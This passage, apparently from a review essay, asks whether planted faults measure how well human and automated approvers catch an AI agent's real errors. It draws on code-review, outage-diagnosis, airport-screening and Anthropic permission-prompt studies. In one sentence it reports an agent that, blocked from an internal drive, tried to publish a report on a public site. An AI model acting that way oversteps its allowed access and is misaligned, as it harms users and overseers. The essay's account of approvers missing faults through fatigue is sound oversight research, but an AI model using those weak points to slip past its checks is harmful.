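Kong and colleagues used a small language model to turn the record of each AEGIS run into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. Texts about similar things get similar lists. They did the same for two collections of real failures and measured the distances between the centres of the three groups. The AEGIS centre was 0.521 from the centre of one real collection and 0.398 from the other, and the two real centres were 0.490 apart. Kong and colleagues argue that the planted failures therefore differ from real ones no more than real ones differ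 among themselves.

They also calculated a silhouette score. For each run, let *a* be the average distance to the other runs in its own group, planted or real, and *b* the average distance to the runs in the other group. The score is

(*b* − *a*) ÷ max(*a*, *b*),

averaged over all the runs. It is close to 1 if the groups are far apart and close to 0 if they overlap. The result was 0.11. A run with that score is about 12% farther from the other group than from its own.

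These results probably reflect the tasks much more than the errors. Both real collections consist of genuine failures, yet their centres are almost as far apart as those of AEGIS and the more distant real collection. Most of that distance must therefore come from something other than whether the failures are genuine, most likely the subject of the task and the way the agents talk to each other. The error can also be a small part of a run, such as one wrong number in thousands of words. If the shop embedded two proposals for the checkout outage, one to roll back Europe and one to roll back Asia, the lists would be almost identical, even though one proposal is a serious mistake.

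As a control, Kong and colleagues could also embed the successful runs they started from. If those runs were as close to the real failures as the altered ones, the method would be measuring something other than the errors.

The measures are also too coarse to put a limit on *D*. Two groups can have the same centre and no members in common. For example, natural explanations could all be 200 words long, while half the planted ones were 100 words and half were 300. Each embedding here has 384 numbers, and a giveaway that affects only one of them would hardly change the silhouette score, but a judge who knew which number to check could use it every time.

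There is some evidence that planted failures have features that distinguish them from real ones. When Kong and colleagues trained models to diagnose planted failures, results on planted failures kept improving with more training. On one of the collections of real failures, results peaked after two passes through the training data and then declined. They think the models had begun to learn the style of the synthetic data. The models may also have been learning the particular tasks.

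AEGIS is more likely to cover the known types of error than to match their real proportions. Each of the 14 types makes up between 6% and 9% of the planted errors, and real failures are unlikely to divide so evenly. Three experts who classified 100 of the runs agreed with the intended types nearly as well as they agreed with each other. This suggests the errors are labeled correctly, but agents might still rarely make them.

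### Matching the mix

The most direct way to get the right mix is to count natural errors and plant faults in the same proportions. Brancas, Carreira and colleagues (2026), in *What Bugs Do Prolog Students Write?*, did this for Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules. They classified the bugs in 200 programs that students later fixed, then built LOGMORPH, a tool that puts each type of bug into correct programs about as often as students make it. For most types, the share among 16,000 generated programs was within two percentage points of the share among the students' bugs.

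The biggest exception was bugs involving the "cut", a command that stops Prolog from looking for other solutions. These made up 6.93% of the students' bugs but only 1.30% of the planted ones. LOGMORPH discards any altered program that still passes its tests, and adding or removing a cut often doesn't change the test results. These figures and the other shares that Brancas and colleagues report imply a distance of at least 0.07 between the two mixes of bugs.

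The shop would have the same problem if it followed the advice to run every faulty proposal and drop the harmless ones. Leaving out the pause in payments does damage only if a customer pays at the wrong moment during the rollback. In a short simulation with few customers, that might never happen, and the testers would then discard a fault that matters in a busy shop. They should therefore count the types again after every check, and plant more of any type that the checks tend to remove. Brancas and colleagues made a similar correction by hand, reducing the weights of two types of bug that nearly always passed the checks.

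The mix can also shift when nobody discards anything. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) made agents' software tools fail in specified proportions. The mix of the 1,905 faults that occurred was a distance of 0.20 from the intended mix, which could in principle change a catch rate by 20 points. No fault occurred in 55 of the 450 runs. The agents' behaviour influenced how many faults each run contained, because agents that made more tool calls ran into more faults.

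A close match between types is also weaker evidence than it appears. Brancas and colleagues used the students' bugs both to set the proportions and to judge the result, so the match mainly confirms that the tool works as they intended. It doesn't show that next year's students will make the same mistakes. Although the mix was nearly right, people could easily have picked out some of the planted bugs. In one program, LOGMORPH added a test of whether an empty list is less than a variable that has no value yet, which no student would write. Brancas and colleagues say that such code is "immediately recognizable as artificial".

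A fault's type is only one of the things that make it representative. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), a comparison of ways to put faults into cloud software, also lists its location, the conditions that trigger it, its context and how the system then fails. The shop's testers might get the share of wrong-service proposals exactly right but choose the wrong service at random from a list of thirty, whereas the agent's real mistakes would mostly involve the shopping cart, which had a release the same day as checkout.

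A poorly matched test may still be useful for some purposes. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026) tested how well agents find the cause of errors in company databases, using both planted faults and ten real incidents. The planted and real faults had no broad type in common, so the distance between types was 1 and the bound on the difference in success rates was uninformative. Yet three OpenAI models finished in the same order on both. That is mildly encouraging for an organization that only wants to know which of two approval screens works better. But a ranking doesn't give the catch rate, and three models would finish in the same order by chance one time in six.

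Realism can also mean having the right proportion of faulty and correct material. He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022) report in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* that programs trained to find bugs often scored above 90% on artificial bugs, but that fewer than 10% of their warnings were right on real code. The researchers attribute this to the mismatch between artificial and real bugs, and they got much better results by adding a second round of training on real ones. But the two figures measure different things. Suppose a detector is right about 90% of faulty code and 90% of sound code, and 1% of code is faulty. In 10,000 pieces of code, it will give 90 correct warnings and 990 false ones, so only about 8% of its warnings will be right, even if the artificial bugs were perfect copies of real ones.

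### When covering every error isn't enough

The claim that every natural type of fault appears among the planted ones can guarantee little, though it may sound the most reassuring of the four. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) shows this with an experiment. The researchers tried to teach three small models to notice and fix their own mistakes in multiplying four-digit numbers and solving four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. They took correct worked solutions, replaced some steps with wrong ones, and followed each wrong step with an admission of the mistake and the right answer. A fifth of the training solutions contained such errors.

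For multiplication, Wu and colleagues studied the mistakes that models made and wrote a program to imitate them, for instance by dropping a carried digit. They then took 100 solutions in which a model had made its own error and had the program generate 10,000 errors for the same step. Depending on the model, the program exactly reproduced between 95.3% and 99.0% of the model's errors at least once.

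Even so, the training raised accuracy in multiplication by less than five points. In Sudoku, it raised two models' accuracy by about ten points and didn't help the third. The trained models were good at recognising planted errors but much worse at recognising natural ones, which came from versions of the same models trained only on correct solutions. The last column of the table shows the gap between the two catch rates. Since the rates can't differ by more than *D*, this gap is a minimum for *D*, give or take a few points of sampling error.

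| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% | 0.22 |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% | 0.86 |

For Gemma 3, the program could reproduce 99.0% of the natural multiplication errors, but the planted and natural sets were still at least 0.63 apart. Wu and colleagues didn't check coverage for Sudoku, so missing error types may account for part of the drop there.

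One reason is that coverage is easy to achieve. An error that the program produces once in 5,000 attempts will usually appear somewhere in 10,000, but it will seldom come up in a model's training. That can't be the whole explanation, because for 70% of Qwen2.5's natural errors and 30% of Gemma 3's, the program gave the exact error a probability above 15%.

Wu and colleagues think context explains the difference. Their program put errors into steps chosen at random, including ones the model would have found easy. A natural error occurs where something has misled the model, and the same thing may mislead it again when it checks. Qwen2.5 recognised 78% of its natural multiplication errors but corrected only 40%, and it repeated the original wrong answer in a quarter of the cases it failed to correct. But Wu and colleagues also tried more elaborate ways of choosing which steps to spoil, and these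 didn't improve the models' ability to correct errors. So an error's location is probably not enough to explain the difference either.

These were very small models doing simple puzzles, and the purpose was to train them, not to test a person. The engineer at the shop also has knowledge that the agent lacks. But some of what misleads the agent could mislead the engineer too. If the shopping cart and checkout both received releases that morning, and both show errors, a tired engineer may blame the cart for the same reason the agent does. A planted proposal to roll back the cart when the cart is plainly healthy has the same type of fault but is much easier to reject. Testers should plant faults in situations where the agent has actually gone wrong, or at least where the evidence supports two explanations.

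The experiment is more directly relevant if the approver is a model, especially one built on the same model as the agent. Like Qwen2.5 checking its own multiplication, such an approver may accept the agent's reasoning where the agent is wrong. It could do very well at catching planted faults of every known type and still approve most of the agent's own mistakes.

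## Whether planted errors are caught as often as real ones

The direct way to test whether approvers catch planted faults as often as natural errors is to show both kinds to the same reviewers, preferably on the same tasks. If the tasks differ, planted faults may seem easier to catch only because testers put them into easier proposals. Few studies have made this comparison. In most of those, the reviewer was a model or another program, and the planted faults were usually easier to catch.

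### Three versions of 42 chip designs

The closest comparison is in *RTLReviewBench*, in which Yasir Mahmud tested how well 12 language models review code for computer chips. Each model received a specification and a short piece of code, and had to judge whether the code was correct without running it. Every specification had a correct and a buggy version of the code, but in the main test each model saw only one version at a time.

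Most of the buggy versions came from language models that tried and failed to write a correct design, so the bugs are natural errors. For 42 of the designs, Mahmud also had a mutant, a copy of the correct version with one small change, such as a reversed comparison. Because the natural error and the mutant share a specification and a correct version, a difference in catch rates can't be due to one set having harder designs.

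Twelve models judging 42 designs gave 504 verdicts on each kind of bug.

| | Natural errors | Mutants |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy versions approved | 28 of 504 | 9 of 504 |
| Catch rate | 94.4% | 98.2% |
| False rejection rate | 22.0% | 20.6% |

The catch rates differed by only four points, but the models missed natural errors three times as often as they missed mutants. If the shop's automated approver had these rates and the agent submitted 1,000 faulty proposals, a test with mutants would predict that 18 would get through, but 56 actually would.

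The false rejection rates are about the same, as expected, because they come from the same correct code. This rules out one simple explanation, that the models were just more inclined to reject code in the session with the mutants.

The result doesn't depend on one weak model either. Llama 3.3 70B missed nine natural errors and four mutants, but the other 11 models together still missed 19 natural errors and only five mutants. Ten of the 12 models missed more natural errors than mutants. GPT-4.1 missed one of each, and Gemini 3.8 Flash missed one mutant and no natural errors.

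Still, the evidence is weaker than 504 verdicts would suggest, because there were only 42 bugs of each kind and a single deceptive bug could fool up to 12 models. Mahmud found the difference very unlikely to be chance, but used a significance test that treats the verdicts as independent.

Mahmud suggests that mutants are easier to catch because only one visible symbol changes, whereas a model's own bug sits in code that the model wrote to look right. The study didn't test this explanation. Familiarity could also explain the difference. The correct versions come from a public benchmark that the reviewing models may have seen in training, and an odd symbol would stand out in familiar code. Changing "Europe" to "Asia" in a correct rollback command is much like making a mutant, and an engineer who has seen the right command many times might notice the change for either reason.

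The kind of mutant also mattered. In a slightly larger set of 50 mutants, the models missed 10 of 600. Six of those misses were on mutants that swapped the two outcomes of a condition. The models missed these 5% of the time, almost as often as natural errors, but never missed a mutant that swapped one logical operator for another. A test using only swapped outcomes would therefore have given nearly the right catch rate, but there were only ten such mutants, so this may be luck.

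### Mislabelled bugs and the Hard split

Six of the original 120 designs labelled buggy were actually sound, and they accounted for half of the apparent misses. Without a check of the labels, natural errors would have looked much harder to catch than they were. Three of the six differed from the correct version only at the start of the simulation. The other three included a delay that made the right output arrive too late for the test. All 12 models correctly approved one of the six.

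Two of the six designs also had a mutant. If Mahmud had left these two in the matched comparison, they could have added up to 24 false misses to the 28 real ones. Labels on natural errors need at least as much checking as labels on planted faults, though testers may be tempted to trust them because the errors are genuine.

On the remaining 114 pairs, the models approved buggy versions 59 times but rejected correct ones 325 times. The Hard split consists of the 22 pairs on which at least half of the models misjudged at least one version. Average accuracy was 67% on these pairs, compared with 86% on all 114, and the best models judged both versions correctly in only 77% of the Hard pairs.

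Most of the Hard split's difficulty comes from correct code that looks wrong, not from bugs that are hard to notice. On average, the 12 models missed about 12% of the buggy versions and rejected about 55% of the correct ones. The shop's equivalent would be a correct rollback that includes an alarming but necessary step. It would be a good test of false rejections, but the testers would learn little from it about missed faults.

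The matched comparison is a good reason not to judge an automated approver by value swaps alone. Its result may not hold for people, because all the reviewers were models. It also may not hold for faults that a model writes, because a model can make a whole explanation support the wrong conclusion, which changing one symbol can't do. Those faults could be as hard to catch as natural errors, or harder. In OpenAI's 2024 critic study, bugs inserted by contractors were harder for people to catch than natural ones, and many of the artificial bugs in BugPilot and SWE-at-Scale were harder for models to repair than real ones.

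### The same type of bug, but real

Mutants might be easy to catch because real errors are of different types, or because real errors of the same types occur in different places. He and colleagues, whose work on bug detectors came up earlier, ran a test that helps separate these explanations. They trained a detector to recognise code that uses the wrong variable. They made artificial bugs by taking working code and replacing a variable at random with another one available at that point, and found real bugs by searching the histories of open-source projects for repairs of the same kind. Both sets therefore contained the same type of bug.

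They then changed the test in two steps:

1. They replaced the artificial bugs with real ones. The share of bugs that the detector found fell by 56%, and the share of its warnings that were right fell by 7%.
2. They added a large amount of sound code, because faulty code is rare in ordinary projects. Only 3% of the detector's warnings were then right.

Only the first step matters for a catch rate. The detector had been nearly perfect on artificial bugs, so it must have found fewer than half of the real ones. The second step mostly shows what happens to warnings when faults are rare. A detector with a different design lost about as much, even when its artificial bugs were chosen by a trained model rather than at random.

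So matching the type of error isn't enough. A random replacement may put a delivery date where a price belongs, whereas a programmer is more likely to confuse two prices. But part of the gap is probably due to practice, because the detector had trained only on artificial bugs. An engineer who gets weekly feedback on planted faults might also get better at catching those in particular, and the shop's testers would then see a rising catch rate that didn't apply to the agent's own errors.

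### Matching the surroundings

If the surroundings of a fault matter, testers can try to copy those too, as Eslamloo and Roy (2026) did in *RXSynth* for Java bugs that make a program fail while running, for example by using an object that doesn't exist. Real examples were scarce. Four standard collections contained 3,202 bugs, of which 938 caused such failures. Only 170 pairs of buggy and repaired code remained after Eslamloo and Roy required the repair to fit within one method, a named block of code that does a particular job.

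They first asked a model to write such bugs without showing it any real ones. The bugs were mostly valid, but the methods around them were shorter and simpler than real methods. They then tried six models with real examples and chose Claude Opus 4.7, whose code was closest to the real code on six measures of structure. For each new pair, the model was given one or two real pairs, the lines the developer had changed, and a target length. It had to make the same kind of mistake in entirely new code.

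Eslamloo and Roy had 4,275 pairs of bugs and repairs after checks by another model. They ran a sample of 500 and could confirm that the bug and its repair worked as intended in 84.2%, though the rest weren't necessarily wrong.

The new methods were structurally close to the real ones, except when the real ones were long. When an example had more than about 20 statements, the model tended to keep the bug but drop some of the surrounding branches, loops and minor steps. Eslamloo and Roy left 13 of the largest real pairs out of their main comparison set, so the close match applies only to the sizes that remained.

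The shop would probably have the same difficulty. Its agent might include last week's log entries among 40 lines of evidence, while a model asked to imitate the mistake might write only six lines. Both proposals rely on the wrong log, but the engineer has much less to read in the imitation.

It isn't clear whether the shorter code makes these bugs easier to catch. Eslamloo and Roy trained detectors on either artificial or real bugs but tested them on real ones, which measures how useful the artificial bugs are for training. Neither kind of training helped much. Given a random buggy method and a random repaired one, the detectors would rate the buggy one as more suspicious about 55% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no special training, were right about 69% of the time but accepted only 41.2% of the repaired methods, so they must have flagged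 nearly all the buggy ones. A method alone may not contain enough information to tell whether it is buggy. Similarly, an engineer may not be able to tell that a proposal relies on old logs if it leaves out their dates.

### The long dispute over mutants

Software engineers have argued about mutants for much longer, usually as a way to grade a program's automated tests. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) summarises some of the evidence. In the first comparison, Daran and Thévenod-Fosse found that mutants and real faults produced quite similar errors and failures. A later comparison, which also included faults planted by hand, concluded that carefully selected mutants give a good indication of how well tests detect real faults. Patterson and colleagues studied methods for deciding which tests to run first and concluded that mutants may not be an effective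 substitute for real faults.

The main argument in favour is the coupling effect. According to *Mutation Analysis* (2022), tests that can detect simple faults will very probably detect complex ones too. The paper cites theory and results from many real programs in support.

Recent work tends to accept mutants with reservations. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) calls them a valid substitute for real faults in many settings, but warns that the standard changes may produce too many simple errors in arithmetic or logic and too few in algorithms or data structures. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) found no earlier systematic comparison of mutants with real faults for programs based on deep learning. Real faults in these programs are hard to collect, and one group could reproduce only 52% of those in existing datasets.

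Even if this dispute were settled entirely in favor of mutants, we would learn little about approvers. An automated test runs the program, so it can detect wrong output however convincing the code looks. The shop's engineer has to judge a proposal by reading it before anything runs, and a convincing explanation can make a fault much harder to notice.

The coupling effect is also a weaker claim than saying that planted faults are as hard to catch as natural errors. Suppose one engineer catches 90% of planted faults and 60% of natural errors, while another catches 70% and 40%. Testing with planted faults would rank the two engineers correctly but overstate how often each catches natural errors by 30 percentage points.

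### Unrealistic weapons in airport scans

Airports use projected weapons to compare screeners and to check that each one meets a minimum standard. The second use depends more on realism. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 such images from their own machines on scales from one to seven. At least 12 screeners rated each image. The researchers included extra images that screeners had originally missed and corrected the results for this.

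In 34% of the images, the screeners saw either a visual flaw or a scene that made no sense. A weapon might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no attacker would leave it. These problems were much more common when the machine projected the weapon onto loose items in a tray (65%) than onto a bag (8%). A crowded bag gives the machine more plausible places to put a weapon, because an X-ray image often doesn't show which object is on top.

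Screeners at this airport caught 88% of projected weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that the screeners would probably catch fewer real ones, because weapons in unrealistic images should be easier to spot. They had no catch rate for real weapons, but they found some indirect support. For images of bags, they looked up how often the airport's screeners had missed each projected weapon over a year. Screeners tended to miss weapons less often in the less realistic images, with a correlation of −0.29. The relationship is fairly weak, and the type of weapon could explain some of it.

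A rough calculation suggests a limit to the damage from unrealistic images. Suppose screeners caught every one of the 34% that were unrealistic. To reach 88% overall, they must have caught

(0.88 − 0.34) ÷ 0.66 ≈ 82%

of the others. So the unrealistic images could have raised the overall result by about six points at most. The remaining images could still differ from real attacks in ways that screeners can't judge, since they hardly ever see a real bomb.

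There is better evidence that projected weapons can be used to compare screeners. Screeners who do well on them also tend to do well in a separate certification test, which is why Riz à Porta and colleagues still consider the projections useful.

At the shop, the equivalent of a gun on a purse might be a proposal to roll back all three regions when only Europe has reported a problem. A few such proposals do no harm and may keep engineers checking the region. If they make up a third of the test, the measured catch rate will probably be higher than the rate for real errors.

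### Are simulated outages easier to diagnose?

Even if the shop uses only its agent's real mistakes, the outage may be artificial. Testers can't break the real checkout service every week, so they break a copy and ask the agent to fix it. If the simulated outage is easier to understand than a real one, the engineer may catch faulty proposals more easily.

Researchers build test systems of this kind to evaluate software that diagnoses outages. They deliberately overload a machine or disrupt a connection, then check whether the software identifies the service where the trouble began. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked how difficult these tests were by writing a very simple program that counts alerts for each service and picks the service with the most. The program's first guess was right more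 often than a leading published method's on 7 of 11 datasets, and was between 2 and 18 points worse on the other four.

This seems to be because most of these outages are easy to locate. In 68% of the 737 cases, only the service that the researchers had broken showed strong symptoms. In 18%, no service did, and in 14%, another service had stronger symptoms. The checkout outage would belong to the first group if only checkout reported errors. If the shopping cart had more errors than checkout, the outage would belong to the last group, and a proposal to roll back the cart would be much more tempting.

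Fang and colleagues then built a harder set. They caused 9,152 faults in a copy of a train-ticket website with 50 services, but kept only the 1,430 that noticeably affected users. Eleven published methods identified the faulty service on their first guess in an average of 21% of cases, and the best did so in 37%.

These results show that simulated outages can range from very easy to very hard, so it makes little sense to ask how hard they are in general. The results don't show that production outages are harder than simulated ones, because the harder outages were artificial too.

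Real outages are still likely to be messier. Cai, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis*, point out that production failures can spread between an application and its database, a route that simple demonstration systems leave out. Important evidence may also be unavailable. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) studies the coding agent Claude Code on real incidents at a large technology company. In all five incidents caused by operations running at the same time, the agent lacked access to something it needed. But Fang and colleagues judged that 733 of their 737 simulated cases also lacked at least one relevant kind of data.

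How hard an outage is to diagnose also depends on what the investigator knows. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) gave an agent the same evidence about the same failures with and without a set of diagnostic rules, which they had derived from the agent's errors on a similar system. The agent got every requested detail right in 14.1% of cases without the rules and 35.9% with them. A fair comparison between simulated and production outages would therefore need investigators who knew both systems equally well.

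None of these studies compares how often planted and real errors are caught. Pham, Ha and Zhang (2024), in *Root Cause Analysis for Microservices based on Causal Inference*, evaluated 21 diagnosis methods and warned that results on synthetic data may not accurately reflect performance in real systems. Another method, *TORAI*, outperformed the methods it was compared with on three test systems and also placed the true causes of real-world failures among its top three suggestions. This is encouraging for potential users of TORAI, but it doesn't show that planted and real failures are equally hard to diagnose.

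Even the ranking of methods may not carry over. *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (2026) compares 16 diagnosis methods on a second release of data from three applications. A third of the comparisons between methods reversed, mostly because one method reacted differently to the kinds of measurements in the new release. The shop could have the same problem if it used simulated outages to choose between two approval screens and the simulation didn't record the same measurements as the live service.

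## What human approvers caught in experiments

Only a few experiments have tested how well people catch known errors in an AI agent's work, and the results vary widely. In one experiment, people stopped an agent from publicly announcing their travels 79% of the time. In another, one programmer in twelve fixed a certain defect in a class timetable. Late in long coding sessions, people blocked about 5% of clearly dangerous commands.

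The experiments involved different people and different work, so ranking these figures would mean little. It is more useful to examine how each result depended on which faults the researchers chose and when people saw them.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic ran the largest of these experiments before it made its automated approver the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their approvals. Partway through each session, the test software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no harm because only the text on the screen had changed. Anthropic also tested its automated approver on the same commands.

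| | Automated approver blocked it | Automated approver allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the automated approver caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, so the testers would have added almost nothing.

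Early in a session, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands. Testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts blocked about 5%, while the automated approver's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Habit or fatigue could explain the drop, but testers who click through prompts quickly may also be more likely to reach fifty of them. Either way, if the shop showed its engineers a planted fault only at the start of a shift, it could get a much higher catch rate than it would later in the day.

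Anyone who reads a clearly dangerous command should reject it, so this experiment, like a value swap, mainly tested whether people were reading. They approved 86% of the dangerous commands, and under the same conditions they would presumably approve an even larger share of proposals whose faults look reasonable.

But the conditions may have made people careless. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted something, and they may have thought Anthropic was judging their code. An engineer whose own shop is losing sales has much more reason to read the prompt, so the catch rate for people working on their own systems could be well above 13.6%.

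The planted dangerous command also had nothing to do with what the agent was doing, which should have made it easier to catch, at least for testers who were following the work. Real dangerous actions often have a reason behind them. At Anthropic, for example, an agent that couldn't upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Someone who had followed that work might find the second step sensible.

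The comparison with the automated approver needs more caution than the testers' own result. Anthropic makes the product and designed the automated approver to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, so it should be best at catching clearly dangerous commands. Rolling back the wrong service at the shop might be none of these, so the 89% is a poor guide to how often the automated approver would catch that mistake. Anthropic also reported no false rejection rate for the testers or the automated approver in this experiment.

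Anthropic also has some evidence from real work that automatic approval lets through less harm. It had a model grade the harm in coding sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic approval, a ratio of about 2.6. In the experiment, people let through nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as the automated approver did. The two ratios measure different things, and users had chosen their own approval mode, perhaps according to how risky their work was. Still, the advantage of automatic approval looks much smaller in real sessions than with obvious planted commands.

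People may also treat a plan differently from a single command. Claude Code users approve nearly all permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Some of those rejections probably just mean the user wants a different approach. Still, the agent's proposal for the checkout outage is closer to a plan, so engineers might read it more carefully than the testers read their prompts.

### Defects that pass the automatic checks

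The 36 people in *Looks Fine to Me* faced subtler faults and caught more of them. Each did six short Python tasks for an imaginary gym's software, with a coding agent that edited the file directly. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made an automatic check fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect that passed the check but broke a written requirement. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

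Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%, but the rate depended heavily on the defect.

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Find clashes in a class timetable | Merges two classes when one starts just as the other ends | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| List who attended each class | Leaves out members who have already attended another class | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Show the status of each machine | Uses the first reading listed instead of the latest | 4 of 12 (33%) |
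| Order a waiting list | Uses the first request listed instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Add up members' bills | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) |

The researchers would have reported a catch rate of 22% if they had used only the three hardest defects, and 57% if they had used only the three easiest. About a dozen people saw each defect, so the individual rates are very uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 8% and 75%. The researchers hadn't noticed such large differences when they tried out the tasks on a small group, so the shop's testers should be careful about judging a fault's difficulty from a few colleagues' reactions.

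The size of the mistake doesn't explain the differences. The timetable defect comes from a single comparison that uses "less than or equal to" where it should use "less than". To find it by testing, a participant has to think of trying one class that ends exactly on the hour and another that starts at that moment. The billing defect is easier to find because almost anyone who reads about refunds might try a charge followed by an equal refund, which should leave zero. At the shop, a fault like the timetable defect might be a plan that starts the rollback at the same moment as the pause, while a few payments are still going through. The engineer would see both steps on the screen but could easily miss the problem with their timing.

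In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required check. But in 23 cases they only did something general, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases their tests produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they misread it. In another four they recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it. Counting recognition instead of successful repair would raise the rate to about 45%. This is closer to a catch rate, because an approver only has to reject a bad proposal.

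People who fixed a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who didn't. Part of the difference is the time it takes to repair code. Python beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. A test of programmers with a different mix of Python skill could therefore have given a very different result with the same six defects. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

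These participants may have caught subtle defects more often than Anthropic's testers caught obvious ones because they had a written list of requirements and were responsible for the finished code. Faults were also far more common. Four of each participant's six tasks had a defect, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session that could include dozens of ordinary prompts. People who keep finding errors have good reason to keep checking, so if the shop's agent is wrong once in twenty proposals, a test in which half the proposals are faulty will probably make engineers seem more careful than they normally are.

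### What people saw just before the fault

Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* worked in two rounds of three tasks each. They fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. Between rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had done. One participant, who had been sure of all three, learned that one had failed and began to suspect a trap. Practice may also have contributed to the improvement.

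Participants went beyond the required check about as often in both rounds, in about 92% of cases in the first and 91% in the second, but their checking improved. The share whose tests exposed the defect rose from 42% to 57%, though that increase could be chance. The clearest improvement was in recognising the defect, from 31% to 54%.

It is hard to use catch trials both to train engineers and to measure them. If the shop tells an engineer on Monday about a missed fault, Tuesday's result may reflect that warning rather than how carefully the engineer checks without a recent reminder. The warning still helps the shop if the extra care lasts.

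Any extra vigilance after a visible failure may wear off quickly. Participants fixed 50% of silent defects (12 of 24) that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 9.1% (1 of 11) when one correct task came in between. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. But the group with a correct task in between had only six people, and one more repair would have doubled its rate. The researchers call the result suggestive, which seems right. They also found no overall benefit from an earlier visible failure, as participants fixed about 39% of silent defects before one and 40% after.

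If the effect is real, the order of the proposals could matter as much as the choice of faults. If the shop's testers put an obvious all-regions rollback just before a stale-log fix, the engineer may reject the rollback, become suspicious and read the next proposal closely. In ordinary work, the stale-log fix would more often follow a long run of correct proposals, when the engineer would be less suspicious. Testers can avoid this bias by spacing planted faults about as far apart as the agent's own errors, but the test will then take much longer.

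### Faulty plans written by a model

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) come closest to the shop's situation in one respect, because their participants reviewed plans and a model had written the faults. They recruited 214 people online, who all reviewed the same plans and drafts for five writing tasks. GPT-4o had written a plan for each task and then a draft that followed it. Two plans had no planted fault. For the other three, the researchers told the model what type of error to include and checked the result by hand.

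| Task | Type of error | What was wrong with the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Report on users' reviews of an app | Incorrect step | It emphasised praise, although many reviews complained about unreliable syncing and lost reminders |
| Summarise a council meeting for the mayor | Missing step | It left out follow-up actions, which the task had asked for |
| Summarise a news story for the Anne Frank House | Unnecessary steps | It added themes such as the importance of the diary, although the museum wanted only the new findings |

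The draft followed the faulty plan faithfully, so participants could not find the error by comparing the two. They had to check the plan against the task or the source material.

Ghosh and colleagues tested whether questions about the plan would make people review it more critically. One group had to choose at least one step and say what the AI had assumed there. A second group picked the most important step and described what would happen if it failed. A third answered both sets of questions, and a fourth answered none. Afterwards everyone wrote feedback on the plan and draft. The researchers defined overreliance as accepting a faulty plan without noticing its error.

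Overreliance was lowest in the group that answered questions about assumptions and highest in the group that answered what-if questions. Only the difference between these two groups was statistically reliable. The paper concludes that questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively, but overreliance in the group that answered them wasn't reliably lower than in the group with no questions.

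A second analysis seems to contradict this one. It estimated how often people in each group correctly judged whether a plan had an error, after adjusting for personal differences such as thinking style. The estimates were 33% for assumption questions, 42% for both sets, 52% for no questions and 58% for what-if questions, the reverse of the order in the simpler analysis. The two analyses also differ on whether people did better on the faulty plans or the sound ones.

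The most likely explanation is that somebody swapped right and wrong answers in the second analysis. If so, the estimates should be 67%, 58%, 48% and 42%, and their order would match the simpler analysis. The paper's interpretation of some of these results also makes sense only if the numbers represent wrong answers. Even after that correction, the paper's tests give conflicting results on whether assumption questions were better than no questions.

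The questions may also have given away some of the faults. For the council summary, one possible answer about the plan's last step was "Action-items are not the focus of executive awareness", which mentioned the action items the plan had left out. For the app reviews, a possible answer about the faulty step mentioned a balanced view of positives and negatives. The what-if questions had the same wording for every task and contained no such hints.

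GPT-4o helped write these answers too. If it wasn't told about the fault, such questions could provide equally useful hints in ordinary work. If it was told, the hints drew on that knowledge, and the same questions would help less with errors nobody had found. The shop would face this problem if it tested an approval screen that showed warnings written by a model, so that model should see only what it would see for an ordinary proposal.

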